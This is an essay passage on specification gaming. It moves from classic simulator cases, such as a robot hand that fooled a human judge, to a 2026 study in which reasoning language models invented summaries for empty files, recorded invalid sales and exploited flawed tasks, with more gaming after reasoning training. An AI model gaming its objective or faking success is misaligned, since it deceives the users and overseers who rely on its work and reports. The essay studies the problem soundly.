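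A designer can learn something from changes in an agent's score, but very little from how silly the agent looks. Gleave and colleagues' blocker looked like a beginner at the end of training, when it was winning 86% of its games.

### Toy bugs or a general gap

People draw opposite conclusions from the classic cases. Krakovna and colleagues treat them as small examples of a general problem. Any written objective leaves out part of what the designer wants, and a search for high scores can produce behaviour that exploits the omission. This argument applies to complex tasks as well as simple ones. A better algorithm can find more intricate loopholes, so an objective that was adequate for a weak agent may fail with a stronger one.

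Specification gaming can persist when people replace the reward formula with their own judgement. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. Outside a simulator, an agent might also influence the objective itself. For example, a hypothetical traffic system meant to satisfy its users could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

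The opposing view is that these cases are toy bugs, amusing but irrelevant to serious systems. The best evidence for it is that small changes fixed or reduced the failures. One change stopped Sims's towers, another stopped the Kheperas from circling, and changing one training level in fifty greatly reduced the coin problem. In each case, somebody had watched the agent and seen what was wrong. The agents had no access to their designers' intentions, so the failures may show only that some formulas were careless. Collections of surprising anecdotes also cannot show that such failures are common.

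However, a repair often leaves another weakness. Krčah's second measure of jumping rewarded a new kind of tall creature, and the improved runner lost to new blockers. Watching also works only if the observer can recognise a failure, and a person looking straight at the robot hand missed its failure.

A sceptic can answer that engineers always work by trial and error, and Krakovna and colleagues agree that further human feedback can correct an agent that exploits mistakes in a learned reward. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers will notice failures in time when a task is too complicated to check by watching. The classic cases don't settle this because their failures were obvious to anyone watching, as when a simulation produced a tower instead of a creature that walked.

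### The dispute tested on language models

Current language models do work that is much harder to check. If specification gaming were a quirk of crude simulators, it should be rare in these models and disappear when they are told not to do it. In 2025 several groups showed that reasoning models sometimes exploit flaws in their tasks, but some of their tests used only one toy game, such as chess or tic-tac-toe.

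*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured specification gaming in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one article was empty, and inventing a summary for it counted as gaming. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

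They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of the time before training would do so about 13% to 27% of the time afterwards. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

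Gaming therefore seems to carry over to new tasks, most strongly to those that resemble the training. Unlike the falling tower, whose trick worked only under the score that had selected it, the models gamed tasks that had never rewarded them. However, improved ability explains part of the increase more simply. Before the training, some models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them, so greater ability would increase the rate of gaming even if their inclination stayed the same.

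More reasoning at the time of the test had a weaker effect. Six models gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference could have been chance. The two Claude models gamed at least as often without any reasoning as with it. Rogero's comparison of test suites is similarly mixed. These results only partly support the idea that stronger systems always find more loopholes.

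The clearest difference from the classic cases is that a language model can read what the user wants, whereas Sims had no way to tell a tower that he wanted it to walk. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced gaming substantially, as did letting the model give up on a task it could not complete. Neither measure eliminated gaming, so ignorance of what the designer wants cannot explain all of it.

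On this evidence, specification gaming also occurs outside toy simulators, contrary to what the sceptics say, but they are partly right that it can be fixed. Simple instructions reduced it a lot, and the differences between models suggest that developers can influence the rate. The rates do not measure how often models game ordinary work, because the researchers built an opportunity into every setting, and some settings were artificial. In one, the test told the model which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question would score best.

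It is unclear how deliberate the gaming is. After reasoning training, models more often wrote that they could get a high score without doing the task. They may have considered this more often, or may only have become more likely to write it down.
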